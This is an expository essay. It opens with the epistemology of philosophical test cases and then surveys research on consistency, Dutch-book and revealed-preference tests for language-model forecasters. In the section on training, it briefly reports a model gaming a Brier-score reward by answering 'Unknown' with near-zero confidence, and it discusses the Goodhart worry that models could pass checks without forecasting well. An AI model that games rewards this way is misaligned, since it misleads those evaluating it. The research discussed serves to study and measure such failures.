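The fake-barn case was a held-out test of Goldman's theory, but a case stops being held-out once someone adds a clause to deal with it. The definitions of knowledge did badly on such tests, but their critics were searching for counterexamples, so the record doesn't show how often a definition would fail on ordinary cases. In a fairer test, people with no favorite theory would write the cases, and theorists would commit to answers before anyone collected verdicts.

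Forecasters can check their predictions against what happens, but philosophers would have to check theirs against more verdicts. If a heuristic distorts old and new verdicts in the same way, a theory that copies the distortion will pass. Williamson similarly points out that an AI program trained on enough human verdicts might predict what people would say about new cases, but this would not reveal which verdicts are true.

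Theories of meaning at least have plenty of new data, because speakers can judge any number of new sentences. The commenter who defended patterns of use also doubts that the more complicated theories have lost predictive success. Williamson accepts prediction as a standard and uses it against a theory by Jeremy Goodman and Harvey Lederman. On their theory, whether "Lois believes that Clark Kent flies" is true depends on which ways of thinking about Clark Kent are salient in the conversation.

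Williamson tests the theory on the sentence "Someone thinks that I am a physicist". The most salient way of thinking is "I am a physicist", and only the speaker can think of himself in that way. The theory should therefore allow a reading on which the sentence is true only if the speaker thinks he is a physicist. Williamson finds no such reading in English. This is the right kind of test, but the judgment is Williamson's own, and it would be better to ask people with no stake in the theory.

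A more independent test is whether an added parameter helps solve problems its inventor wasn't working on. Between 1959 and 1963, Kripke added a set of possible worlds to logicians' models to handle "possibly" and "necessarily". Computer scientists later treated the worlds as states of a computer, and economists used them to model what people know about each other's knowledge. These successes don't depend on the verdicts Kripke's models were meant to fit.

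According to Williamson, hyperintensional theories have found far fewer uses outside metaphysics in more than three decades. Their limited use is better evidence against them than their number of parameters, though a theory of meaning could be true without being useful to computer scientists.

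## Consistency checks on language-model forecasters

Language models now forecast about as well as professionals. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson reports a statistical tie between the ten best AI forecasters and a team of ten professionals on the forecasting platform Metaculus. People will want to ask such models about the 2030s, but it will take years to learn whether those forecasts are good.

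Live benchmarks have the same delay. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, collected new questions daily from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, but could score the models' answers only after the events. A tester can ask about past events instead, but a model may have been trained on the answers. For a new kind of event, there may be no suitable past questions, as was the case for pandemics before 2020.

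Logical relations between forecasts are available for checking straight away, because a tester can tell that forecasts are incoherent without waiting for the outcome.

### Ten checks and a price for failing them

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built a test from ten such relations. Let F(P) be the model's forecast that P will happen. Three of the checks are:

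- Negation: F(P) + F(not P) = 1.
- Conditional: F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q).
- Expected evidence: F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not Q) × (1 − F(Q)).

Suppose a model forecasts a 40% chance of a recession, a 30% chance that the government is reelected if there is a recession, and a 60% chance if there isn't. By the expected-evidence check, its overall forecast of reelection should be 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 60%, or 48%.

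The paraphrase check requires equal forecasts for two wordings of the same question. If P implies Q, the consequence check requires the forecast for Q to be at least as high as the forecast for P. Two more checks require the forecasts F(P and Q) and F(P or Q) to stay within the limits set by F(P) and F(Q), and another requires them to add up to F(P) + F(Q). A further check requires F(P or Q) to equal F(P) + F(Q but not P). The last check extends the conditional check to three events.

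A model's answer to the same question varies from one run to the next, so hardly any forecaster would pass if the equations had to hold exactly. Paleka and colleagues therefore measure the size of each violation, using a version of the Dutch book. Their market maker changes its prices as people trade, because at fixed prices a trader could repeat a winning set of bets forever and make an infinite profit from even a tiny inconsistency. Someone who moves the price of a claim from p to p′ earns log p′ − log p dollars if the claim is true, and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) dollars if it is false. The inconsistency of a set of forecasts is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee.

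If a model forecasts 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation, the trader does best by moving the prices to about 0.449 and 0.551, which add up to 1. If the event happens, she loses 10.65 cents on the first price and gains 11.66 cents on the second. If it doesn't, she gains 9.62 cents on the first and loses 8.61 cents on the second. Either way she gains about 1 cent overall, so the inconsistency is about 0.01. Paleka and colleagues count a set of forecasts as failing if its inconsistency is 0.01 or more.

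Forecasts of 0.89 for an event and 0.01 for its negation also add up to 0.1 less than 1, but their inconsistency is about 0.057. This value is reasonable because the first forecast implies odds of about 8 to 1 on the event and the second implies 99 to 1.

A second measure compares each gap with the random error of a forecaster who estimates every probability by simulating the world 400 times.

### Do consistent models forecast better?

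Paleka and colleagues needed questions with known answers, so they took 242 from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold and had a language model write 1,000 more from news articles. All of them resolved between May and August 2024. GPT-4o then combined them into related sets. A model also rated how relevant the questions were to each other, to avoid combining unrelated questions, such as asking for SpaceX's value given the growth of Sri Lanka's rice harvest.

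The 15 forecasters tested were built from versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1, o1-mini and o1-preview, all of which are now old. Some answered immediately and others reasoned first. Nearly all were given 500 sets of questions for each check. Even o1-mini, a reasoning model, failed the negation check on 58% of the question pairs from forecasting platforms and 52% of those from news articles.

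Paleka and colleagues then compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score. They excluded any forecaster with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. Including models that were both inaccurate and inconsistent would have made the relationship look stronger. In the table, a positive correlation means more inconsistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

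| Check | Does always saying 50% pass? | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | No | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conditional with three events | No | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| "P or Q" as P plus "Q but not P" | No | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Limits on "P and Q" | Yes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | Yes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Yes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | Yes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
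| Expected evidence | Yes | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Sum of "and" and "or" | Yes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Limits on "P or Q" | Yes | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| Average of all ten | No | 0.62 | 0.49 |

These figures use the trader's profit. With the second measure, the overall correlations are higher, at 0.85 and 0.66.

The 0.92 is the highest of 40 correlations (ten checks, two sets of questions and two measures) and the only one above 0.9, so it probably overstates the true relationship. The sample is also small. At most 14 forecasters remained after the exclusions, and several used the same underlying model. Even with 14 independent forecasters, a measured correlation of 0.60 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.86.

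Part of the relationship between consistency and accuracy must come from general ability, because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, also correlated with the Brier scores, at 0.55 for the platform questions and 0.38 for the news questions. Average inconsistency correlated slightly more strongly, so the checks may add some information beyond a general exam.

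Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that always says 50% passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. By their definitions, it also passes four others and fails three. One of the three is the conditional check, where its inconsistency is about 0.07 because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. The three checks it fails are also the ones that correlate best with accuracy on the news questions. This makes sense, because a model can do well on the other seven just by keeping all its answers close to 50%.

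Passing all ten checks wouldn't prove that a forecaster's probabilities reflect any knowledge of the world. A forecaster that treats every basic question as a separate coin toss would give 50% to P, 25% to "P and Q" and 75% to "P or Q", and it would pass every check on logically unrelated questions. A consistent model of the world can also be wrong, even if, as Paleka and colleagues plausibly expect, it is difficult to satisfy a wide range of checks without one.

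A good forecaster can also fail a badly written check. "Will the president win reelection?" and "Will someone else win?" are not exact opposites if the election might be canceled. Paleka and colleagues used another language model to check for such mistakes and reject the faulty question sets.

### Adjusting forecasts to pass

A trader who exploits inconsistent prices moves them until they are consistent. Paleka and colleagues used this to build ArbitrageForecaster, a program that corrects a language model's forecasts. It generates related questions, collects the model's forecasts for these and the original question, and treats the forecasts as prices. It then returns the original question's price after the trader has finished. For example, if the model forecasts 70% for a question and 40% for a paraphrase of it, the program returns about 55.5%.

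ArbitrageForecaster's adjusted forecasts aren't automatically consistent, because the paraphrase used to check a question has paraphrases of its own. Suppose the model gives 50% to a question, 60% to its paraphrase and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. ArbitrageForecaster then returns about 55% for the first and 65% for the second. Repeating the procedure on its own output should help, but with all ten checks, each round multiplies the number of model calls by 49. Four rounds would take about 5.8 million calls and cost around $2,500 per question, even with the cheap GPT-4o mini. Paleka and colleagues therefore tried only three of the checks, with up to four rounds.

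The table gives the results on news questions after four rounds. Lower numbers are better throughout.

| | GPT-4o mini | Adjusted for negation | Adjusted for paraphrase | Adjusted for both | Adjusted for expected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
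| Conditional | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
| Average of all ten | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

Every version improved on the checks it was adjusted for. Adjusting for negation reduced negation violations by almost 90%, but it doubled conditional violations, raised the average violation over all ten checks by half and made the forecasts less accurate. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method overfits and doesn't reliably improve accuracy or consistency on held-out checks. The version adjusted for expected evidence is a partial exception, since it improved on all ten checks and was slightly more accurate.

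A more consistent forecast can be less accurate, partly because the trader's profit is guaranteed only for the question and its negation taken together. Suppose a model's forecasts are 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation. The adjustment lowers the forecast for the event from 50% to 44.9%, which makes it less accurate if the event happens. Only the forecast for the negation improves. If the model is worse at negated questions, the adjustment can therefore move some of that error to the original question.

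The paraphrase and expected-evidence versions may have become more accurate because both combine several forecasts that bear on the same event, and averaging cancels some of the random error. That improvement would be unrelated to consistency.

Paleka and colleagues also warn against using consistency as a training target, citing Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim at it. A model could learn to pass the checks without learning to forecast. One remedy they suggest is an adversary that keeps generating checks the model is likely to fail, so that the model cannot prepare for a fixed list.

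### Training on outcomes or on consistency

A model can become more consistent without being trained for consistency. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on about 52,000 questions drawn from news articles, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine. The model gave an answer and a probability that the answer was right. The reward depended on the answer and on a form of the Brier score, and did not measure consistency.

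Chandak and colleagues then tested the model on questions from Paleka and colleagues that resolve by 2028. The guaranteed profit fell by 15% on average, and nine of the ten checks improved. Violations of the limits on "P and Q" fell by 75%. Negation violations rose by 46%, however, and by the second measure the overall improvement was only 4%. (The paper's main text gives 44% and 19%, but the results for the separate checks average out to 15% and 4%.)

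This is modest evidence from one trained model, but the checks were held out, so the improvement suggests that the model's picture of the world became more coherent. The negation result shows that a forecaster can become more accurate and still get worse on a particular check.

Accuracy scores can also be poor training targets. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded only the Brier score, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Their version of the score doesn't penalize a wrong answer given with zero confidence, so this was a safe response to hard questions. Adding a separate reward for correct answers reduced the figure to about 4%.

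In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) worry that a model can earn rewards on yes-or-no questions without reasoning properly. They propose extra rewards for consistent reasoning and for good answers to related questions, but report no test of the idea. They cite an encouraging case from a Metaculus tournament for bots, where the winner had its model also consider neighboring possibilities. For a question on whether the economy would first shrink in the fall, for instance, it would also ask the model about the summer and the winter.

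*Position* (2026) makes a broader case for training language models on how their answers to related inputs fit together. One option is to add a penalty for inconsistency to the usual training objective, and another is to move the model's answers to the nearest consistent set. Rewarding consistency alone would be a mistake, since a model can pass seven of the ten checks by always answering 50%. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes penalties that cover every implication of coherence, and likewise says that they should complement rather than replace other training signals.

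### Using the evidence behind each forecast

A tester who finds an inconsistency often can't tell which forecast to change. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote at 40%, and the chance of winning by at least 5% at 50%. The second event implies the first, so it can't be more likely. The nearest consistent forecasts are 45% for both. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, this adjustment improves both forecasts. But if they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already correct and the adjustment makes it worse.

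Even in the second case, the total squared error falls from 0.04 to 0.025. With constraints like this one, moving to the nearest consistent forecasts never increases the total squared distance from the true probabilities. The first forecast still becomes less accurate, which matters to someone who needed only that one.

Yuan and colleagues look for the answer in the reasons behind the forecasts. One forecast might rest on national polls and the other on a party's internal disputes, and a reader of both could judge which deserves more weight. Their method has three steps:

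1. A language model writes related questions, such as the negation of the original, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a series of events that each imply the next.
2. GPT-5.1 searches the web and gives a forecast for each question, with its reasons.
3. A smaller model reads all the questions, forecasts and reasons together and revises the forecasts.

In training, Yuan and colleagues penalized the smaller model roughly equally for a high Brier score, for inconsistency and for moving far from the original forecasts. They tested it on 1,587 questions released between May and July 2026, after the model came out.

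GPT-5.1's original probabilities for an event and its negation typically added up to about 22 percentage points above or below 100%. It was also less accurate on the negations, with a Brier score of 0.176 against 0.152 for the original questions, although each pair concerned the same event. This fits the explanation of why adjusting for negation made GPT-4o mini's forecasts worse.

The table compares the full method with other approaches. Each figure is the change from GPT-5.1's original forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements.

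| Method | Brier score | Probabilities that should add up to 100% | Probabilities in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained without the inconsistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Trained without the reasons | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Trained on ten runs of one question, without related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Average of ten runs, with no training | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
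| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to satisfy the constraints | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Removing the reasons loses most of the gain in accuracy. Removing either the inconsistency penalty or the related questions changes the Brier score only slightly, and the differences are not statistically significant. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from training a model on outcomes to weigh the reasons behind forecasts. The penalty makes the forecasts more consistent without clearly reducing accuracy. This is useful in itself, because it is hard to act on forecasts that contradict each other.

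Simply averaging ten runs also made the forecasts more accurate and more consistent. ArbitrageForecaster's small accuracy gains from paraphrases and expected evidence could easily have come from averaging.

The comparison also shows that consistency is a better measure of accuracy when models have not been prompted or trained to be consistent. Among the 2024 models, which had not been adjusted to pass the checks, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate. In this comparison, GPT-5.1 satisfied every constraint when told to, but its forecasts got worse. Adding the penalty to the training removed most of the remaining violations but did not improve accuracy. The number of violations alone is therefore a poor basis for ranking these methods.

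Yuan and colleagues tested the model on new questions but with the same three types of constraint it had trained on, so the 82% to 90% reductions they report for the separate constraints may not extend to other types. ArbitrageForecaster also did well on the checks it was adjusted for but showed faults on others, such as conditional probabilities, which Yuan and colleagues did not test. The version trained without the penalty is more reassuring because its violations fell by 37% to 67%, depending on the constraint, although nothing in its training rewarded consistency.

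## Tests that are necessary and sufficient: coherence and revealed preference

A model can pass many consistency checks and still be incoherent. Suppose only one candidate can win an election, and a model gives each of three candidates a 50% chance. Any two of these forecasts are consistent, because they add up to 100%. A tester who checks the candidates only in pairs will therefore miss that all three add up to 150%.

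A representation theorem can show that a list of conditions is necessary and sufficient for behavior to be explained by some probability distribution, some utility function or some combination of the two. (A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers.) If the behavior fails any of the conditions, no such explanation exists, and if it meets them all, at least one does.

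Andrews argues that these theorems are a good basis for testing language models because, if a model's answers pass, no further test of the same answers can fault them by the same standard. A fair test of coherence never fails answers that match a probability distribution, so answers known to match one must pass every other fair test. The test therefore never passes incoherent answers, though many bad reasoners may pass because they are coherent.

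### The largest guaranteed profit

De Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it. The largest profit that a trader can guarantee by betting against the set measures how incoherent it is.

Suppose a model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to n events. List every outcome that the events can distinguish, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. A trader buys bᵢ tickets that each pay $1 if event i happens, with negative numbers for sales. Ignoring the signs, her numbers of tickets may add up to at most 1. Her profit in outcome j is

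b₁(M₁ⱼ − p₁) + b₂(M₂ⱼ − p₂) + ... + bₙ(Mₙⱼ − pₙ).

The bettor chooses the bets that maximize her profit in the worst outcome. Finding these bets is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The largest profit she can guarantee is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent.

In an example from *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026), a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall in a stock, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to "a small fall or a small rise". The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is only 0.7833. The trader buys a third of a ticket on each of the first two events for a total of 26.11 cents, and sells a third of a ticket on the combined event for 27.22 cents. If the stock has a small fall or rise, one of her tickets pays exactly what she owes on the ticket she sold. Otherwise no ticket pays. She keeps 1.11 cents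 either way, a sure profit of 0.0111 per unit staked.

No other bets guarantee a larger profit. Raising the first two probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the third by the same amount would make them coherent. At coherent prices the trader can't guarantee any profit, and moving each price by 0.0111 changes her profit by at most 0.0111. In general, the largest guaranteed profit equals the smallest ε such that changing each forecast by at most ε can make the forecasts coherent. For the three election candidates this profit is about 0.167, because each forecast has to fall from 1/2 to 1/3.

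### Incoherent forecasts of stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar used this measure to test 15 language models on 100 stock-days, each a particular stock on a particular date in late 2025. They showed the models the stock's previous 60 daily returns and divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges: a large fall, a small fall, a small rise and a large rise. These ranges can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. The models answered each question in a separate session, as they would if the questions came from different users. The experiment used 365,100 queries across all its variations.

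The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2, almost 100 times as much. Rounding could account for at most 0.00005. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, but their rankings by profit and by accuracy were very similar (rank correlation 0.91).

This correlation is stronger than most of those Paleka and colleagues found with their ten selected checks, but it comes from one type of question, and general ability may again explain part of it. Some models were also trained on data from after the dates they were forecasting, which may have affected their accuracy scores.

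Andrews and Sarkar then added irrelevant details to the prompts for GPT-OSS-120B, which could increase its incoherence about tenfold. It became less coherent when the user mentioned having had coffee or having a phone battery at 70%. Its incoherence rose most when the user expressed optimism about the stock or reported a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. The same note accompanied every question, so the gut-feeling note may have pulled the forecasts for both an event and its opposite toward 70%, although the two should add up to 100%.

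Adding useful information to the prompt did not reliably make the model more coherent. A count of past returns in each range helped, but the company's name or a news headline made the model less coherent. Averaging repeated answers made little difference, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs.

Asking all 14 questions together almost eliminated the incoherence. This is a much easier test, because a model given all the questions can make its answers consistent without any more information about the stock.

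When Andrews and Sarkar asked about a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead, the average guaranteed profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times the average for the next day's return.

### Purchases that no preferences explain

Economists have a similar test for preferences. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much. If the other bundle cost less, she reveals that she likes the first more.

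Suppose a shopper spends $100 a week on tea and coffee. The prices and the first purchase below come from Hammond and Traub (2012), *A Three-Stage Experimental Test of Revealed Preference*.

| | Price of tea | Price of coffee | Purchase | Cost of the other week's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1.25 | $1.00 | 64 teas, 20 coffees | $89 |
| Week 2 | $1.00 | $1.25 | 20 teas, 64 coffees | $89 |

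In week 1 she could have bought the second bundle and had $11 left over, so she prefers the first. In week 2 she could have bought the first bundle and had $11 left over, so she prefers the second. If more is always better, no utility function can explain both purchases.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) extends this idea to chains of purchases. Suppose she chose A when she could afford B, then B when she could afford C. Under GARP, she cannot then choose C when A would have cost less than she spent. The same rule applies to longer chains. By Afriat's theorem, published in 1967, a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if there is one utility function that they all maximize. This function can always be chosen to be continuous, increasing and concave, where concave roughly means that additional goods add less and less utility.

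One can prove sufficiency by constructing the function. The purchases satisfy GARP exactly when there are numbers uₜ, one for each purchase, and positive numbers λₜ such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of purchase s at the prices of week t − amount spent in week t).

Here uₜ is the utility of purchase t, and λₜ is roughly the value of an extra dollar in week t. For the purchases in the table, u₂ − u₁ can be at most −11λ₁, and u₁ − u₂ can be at most −11λ₂, so each utility would have to be lower than the other, which is impossible.

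Now suppose the shopper instead buys 60 teas and 32 coffees in week 2. This would have cost $107 in week 1, so she couldn't have afforded it then. The numbers u₁ = 0, u₂ = 12, λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = 1 satisfy the inequalities. Give every bundle a utility equal to the smaller of

2 × (its cost in week 1 − 100) and 12 + (its cost in week 2 − 100).

No bundle she could afford in week 1 has a utility above 0, and none she could afford in week 2 has a utility above 12. Her purchases reach these values, so the function explains both. Many other functions would too, and nothing here shows that she had any of them in mind.

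Afriat also proposed a measure of how far purchases are from satisfying GARP, called the critical cost efficiency index. It is the largest fraction e for which the violations disappear when a bundle counts as affordable only if it costs at most e times what the shopper spent. The index is 0.89 for the two purchases in the table, which means the shopper wasted at most 11% of her money.

There is some evidence that the index measures something useful about people. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2010) gave a series of such choices to members of a representative panel of Dutch households. Households in which the person responsible for finances scored one standard deviation higher had 15% to 19% more wealth than others with similar incomes and family structures. This correlation doesn't show that consistent choices made anyone richer.

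### Beliefs and preferences together

An agent can have coherent beliefs and consistent preferences but fail to act on its beliefs. *Savage in the Market* (Echenique and Saito, 2015) gives a test that covers both beliefs and preferences. It applies to people who buy tickets that each pay $1 in one state of the world, such as rain. Their purchases fit subjective expected utility if one set of probabilities for the states and one concave utility function for money can explain every purchase.

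Suppose someone buys tickets on Saturday's weather twice, without learning anything about the weather in between.

| | Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | Budget | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1.25 | $1.00 | $100 | 48 rain, 40 dry |
| Tuesday | $1.00 | $1.25 | $200 | 80 rain, 96 dry |

On Monday she buys more rain tickets than dry ones even though rain tickets cost more. An extra dollar is worth no more to her when she is richer, so she must think rain is at least 1.25 times as likely as dry weather. By the same reasoning, on Tuesday she must think dry weather is at least 1.25 times as likely as rain. No fixed probabilities explain both purchases, but the purchases still satisfy GARP because Tuesday's would have cost $196 on Monday, when she had only $100.

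Echenique and Saito's general condition uses pairs of payoffs, with the larger payoff first. Each state must appear equally often in first and second place, and so must each purchase, so that the unknown probabilities and the value of an extra dollar cancel out. The condition is that when one divides the price of the first payoff by the price of the second in each pair and multiplies the results, the product never exceeds 1. Here the pairs are Monday's 48 and 40 and Tuesday's 96 and 80, and the product is 1.25 × 1.25, or about 1.56. Echenique and Saito prove that purchases meet this condition if and only if subjective expected utility with a concave utility function explains them. A linear program can check whether purchases meet the condition.

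Some people pass the weaker test but fail this one. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2019) reports experiments in which most participants' choices fit some utility function but not subjective expected utility. As of August 2026, Andrews knew of no such test of language models.

However, someone who fails may be reasoning well. The buyer in the example might need her first few dollars for a taxi if it rains, but enjoy any extra money more on a dry day. Both purchases would then make sense. Subjective expected utility rules this out because it requires a dollar to be equally useful in every state. Echenique and Saito give a weaker condition that allows the difference. Andrews points out that subjective expected utility also excludes a preference for known risks over unknown ones, which some people consider reasonable. A representation theorem proves that a condition is necessary for fitting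 a particular standard, but it doesn't prove that good reasoners must fit that standard.

### Absurd beliefs and terrible aims

Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. Similarly, an agent that always prefers more suffering to less can satisfy GARP. Andrews warns that the beliefs and utility function behind a model's consistent choices "could be terrible".

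These tests are also easy to pass by hard-coding. A program that always spends all its money on tea satisfies GARP at any prices and with any budget. So does a program that always spends half its money on tea and half on coffee, because this rule maximizes the number of teas multiplied by the number of coffees.

The guarantee that no further test can fault the answers applies only to the questions asked. As a tester adds events, the largest guaranteed profit can rise but never fall. When Andrews and Sarkar took forecasts for two stocks and added questions about what both would do on the same day, the average guaranteed profit against GPT-OSS-120B rose by 0.0024, more than the original average for a single stock.

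Wording also matters for preferences. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 divide 100 points between two goods at 25 different sets of prices. They ran this 100 times for each of four kinds of choice, and between 81 and 95 of each 100 runs had no violations. When they restated the same prices as points per unit instead of units per point, the average efficiency index for choices about sharing money with another person fell from 0.997 to 0.698. The original runs did pass the test, but they didn't show that the model had stable preferences. Andrews therefore recommends describing each problem in several ways and testing all the answers together.

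### How often random choices pass

A single purchase always satisfies GARP, however foolish it is. Afriat's theorem still holds, but the test has no power to detect bad choices. Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, measured power as the chance that random choices fail, where each choice is equally likely to fall anywhere on the budget line (the bundles that use up the whole budget). This power equals 1 − f, where f is the false-pass rate among random choosers.

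In the tea and coffee example, the two budget lines cross at about 44.4 of each drink. A shopper violates GARP only if she buys more tea than this in week 1 and less in week 2. If she chooses at random, each of these has a 4/9 chance, so the test catches her with probability 16/81, or about 20%. If good reasoners always pass, a pass multiplies the odds that she is a good reasoner by only about 1.25.

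Tolerating small violations weakens the test further. After the first purchase in the table, a random second purchase satisfies GARP with probability 5/9. Hammond and Traub calculate that the probability rises to 7/9 if the tester accepts an efficiency of 0.9.

Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013) explain in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* that nobody can fail the test if the budget lines never cross. This is a problem for ordinary shopping data, because real incomes and prices tend to change in ways that rarely make budget lines cross. Experimenters can choose budget lines that cross. In two experiments that Andreoni and colleagues examine, random choices would fail 75% of the time in one and 91% in the other, which had more budgets. With the 25 budgets that Chen and colleagues used, 99.9% of simulated random choosers failed, so GPT-3.5 was clearly not choosing at random.

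Adding more goods, by contrast, makes the test easier for random choices to pass. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, give an example with two budgets in which random choices pass 82% of the time with two goods and 95% with three. They prove that, for a fixed number of purchases, the share that pass approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows, provided that relative prices keep varying.

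To violate GARP, a shopper must at some point spend heavily on goods that are then relatively expensive, as the shopper in the table did with tea. Random spending across many goods is usually too even for this to happen. In simulations based on grocery prices, over 90% of random choosers passed with ten purchases of nine goods. Even with 50 purchases, 95% passed when there were 20 goods. Andrews suggests that GARP may be more demanding for language models in richer settings than the one Chen and colleagues used. The simulations suggest enriching the setting with more budgets rather than more goods.

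These figures apply only to random choosers. Andreoni and colleagues describe a pair of budgets on which random choices fail about 12% of the time. If they instead suppose that a bad chooser picks at random from the bundles that real subjects chose, the failure rate can be 25% or zero, depending on where those bundles lie. Adding budgets doesn't always help either, since the program that spends half its money on each good passes no matter how many the tester adds.
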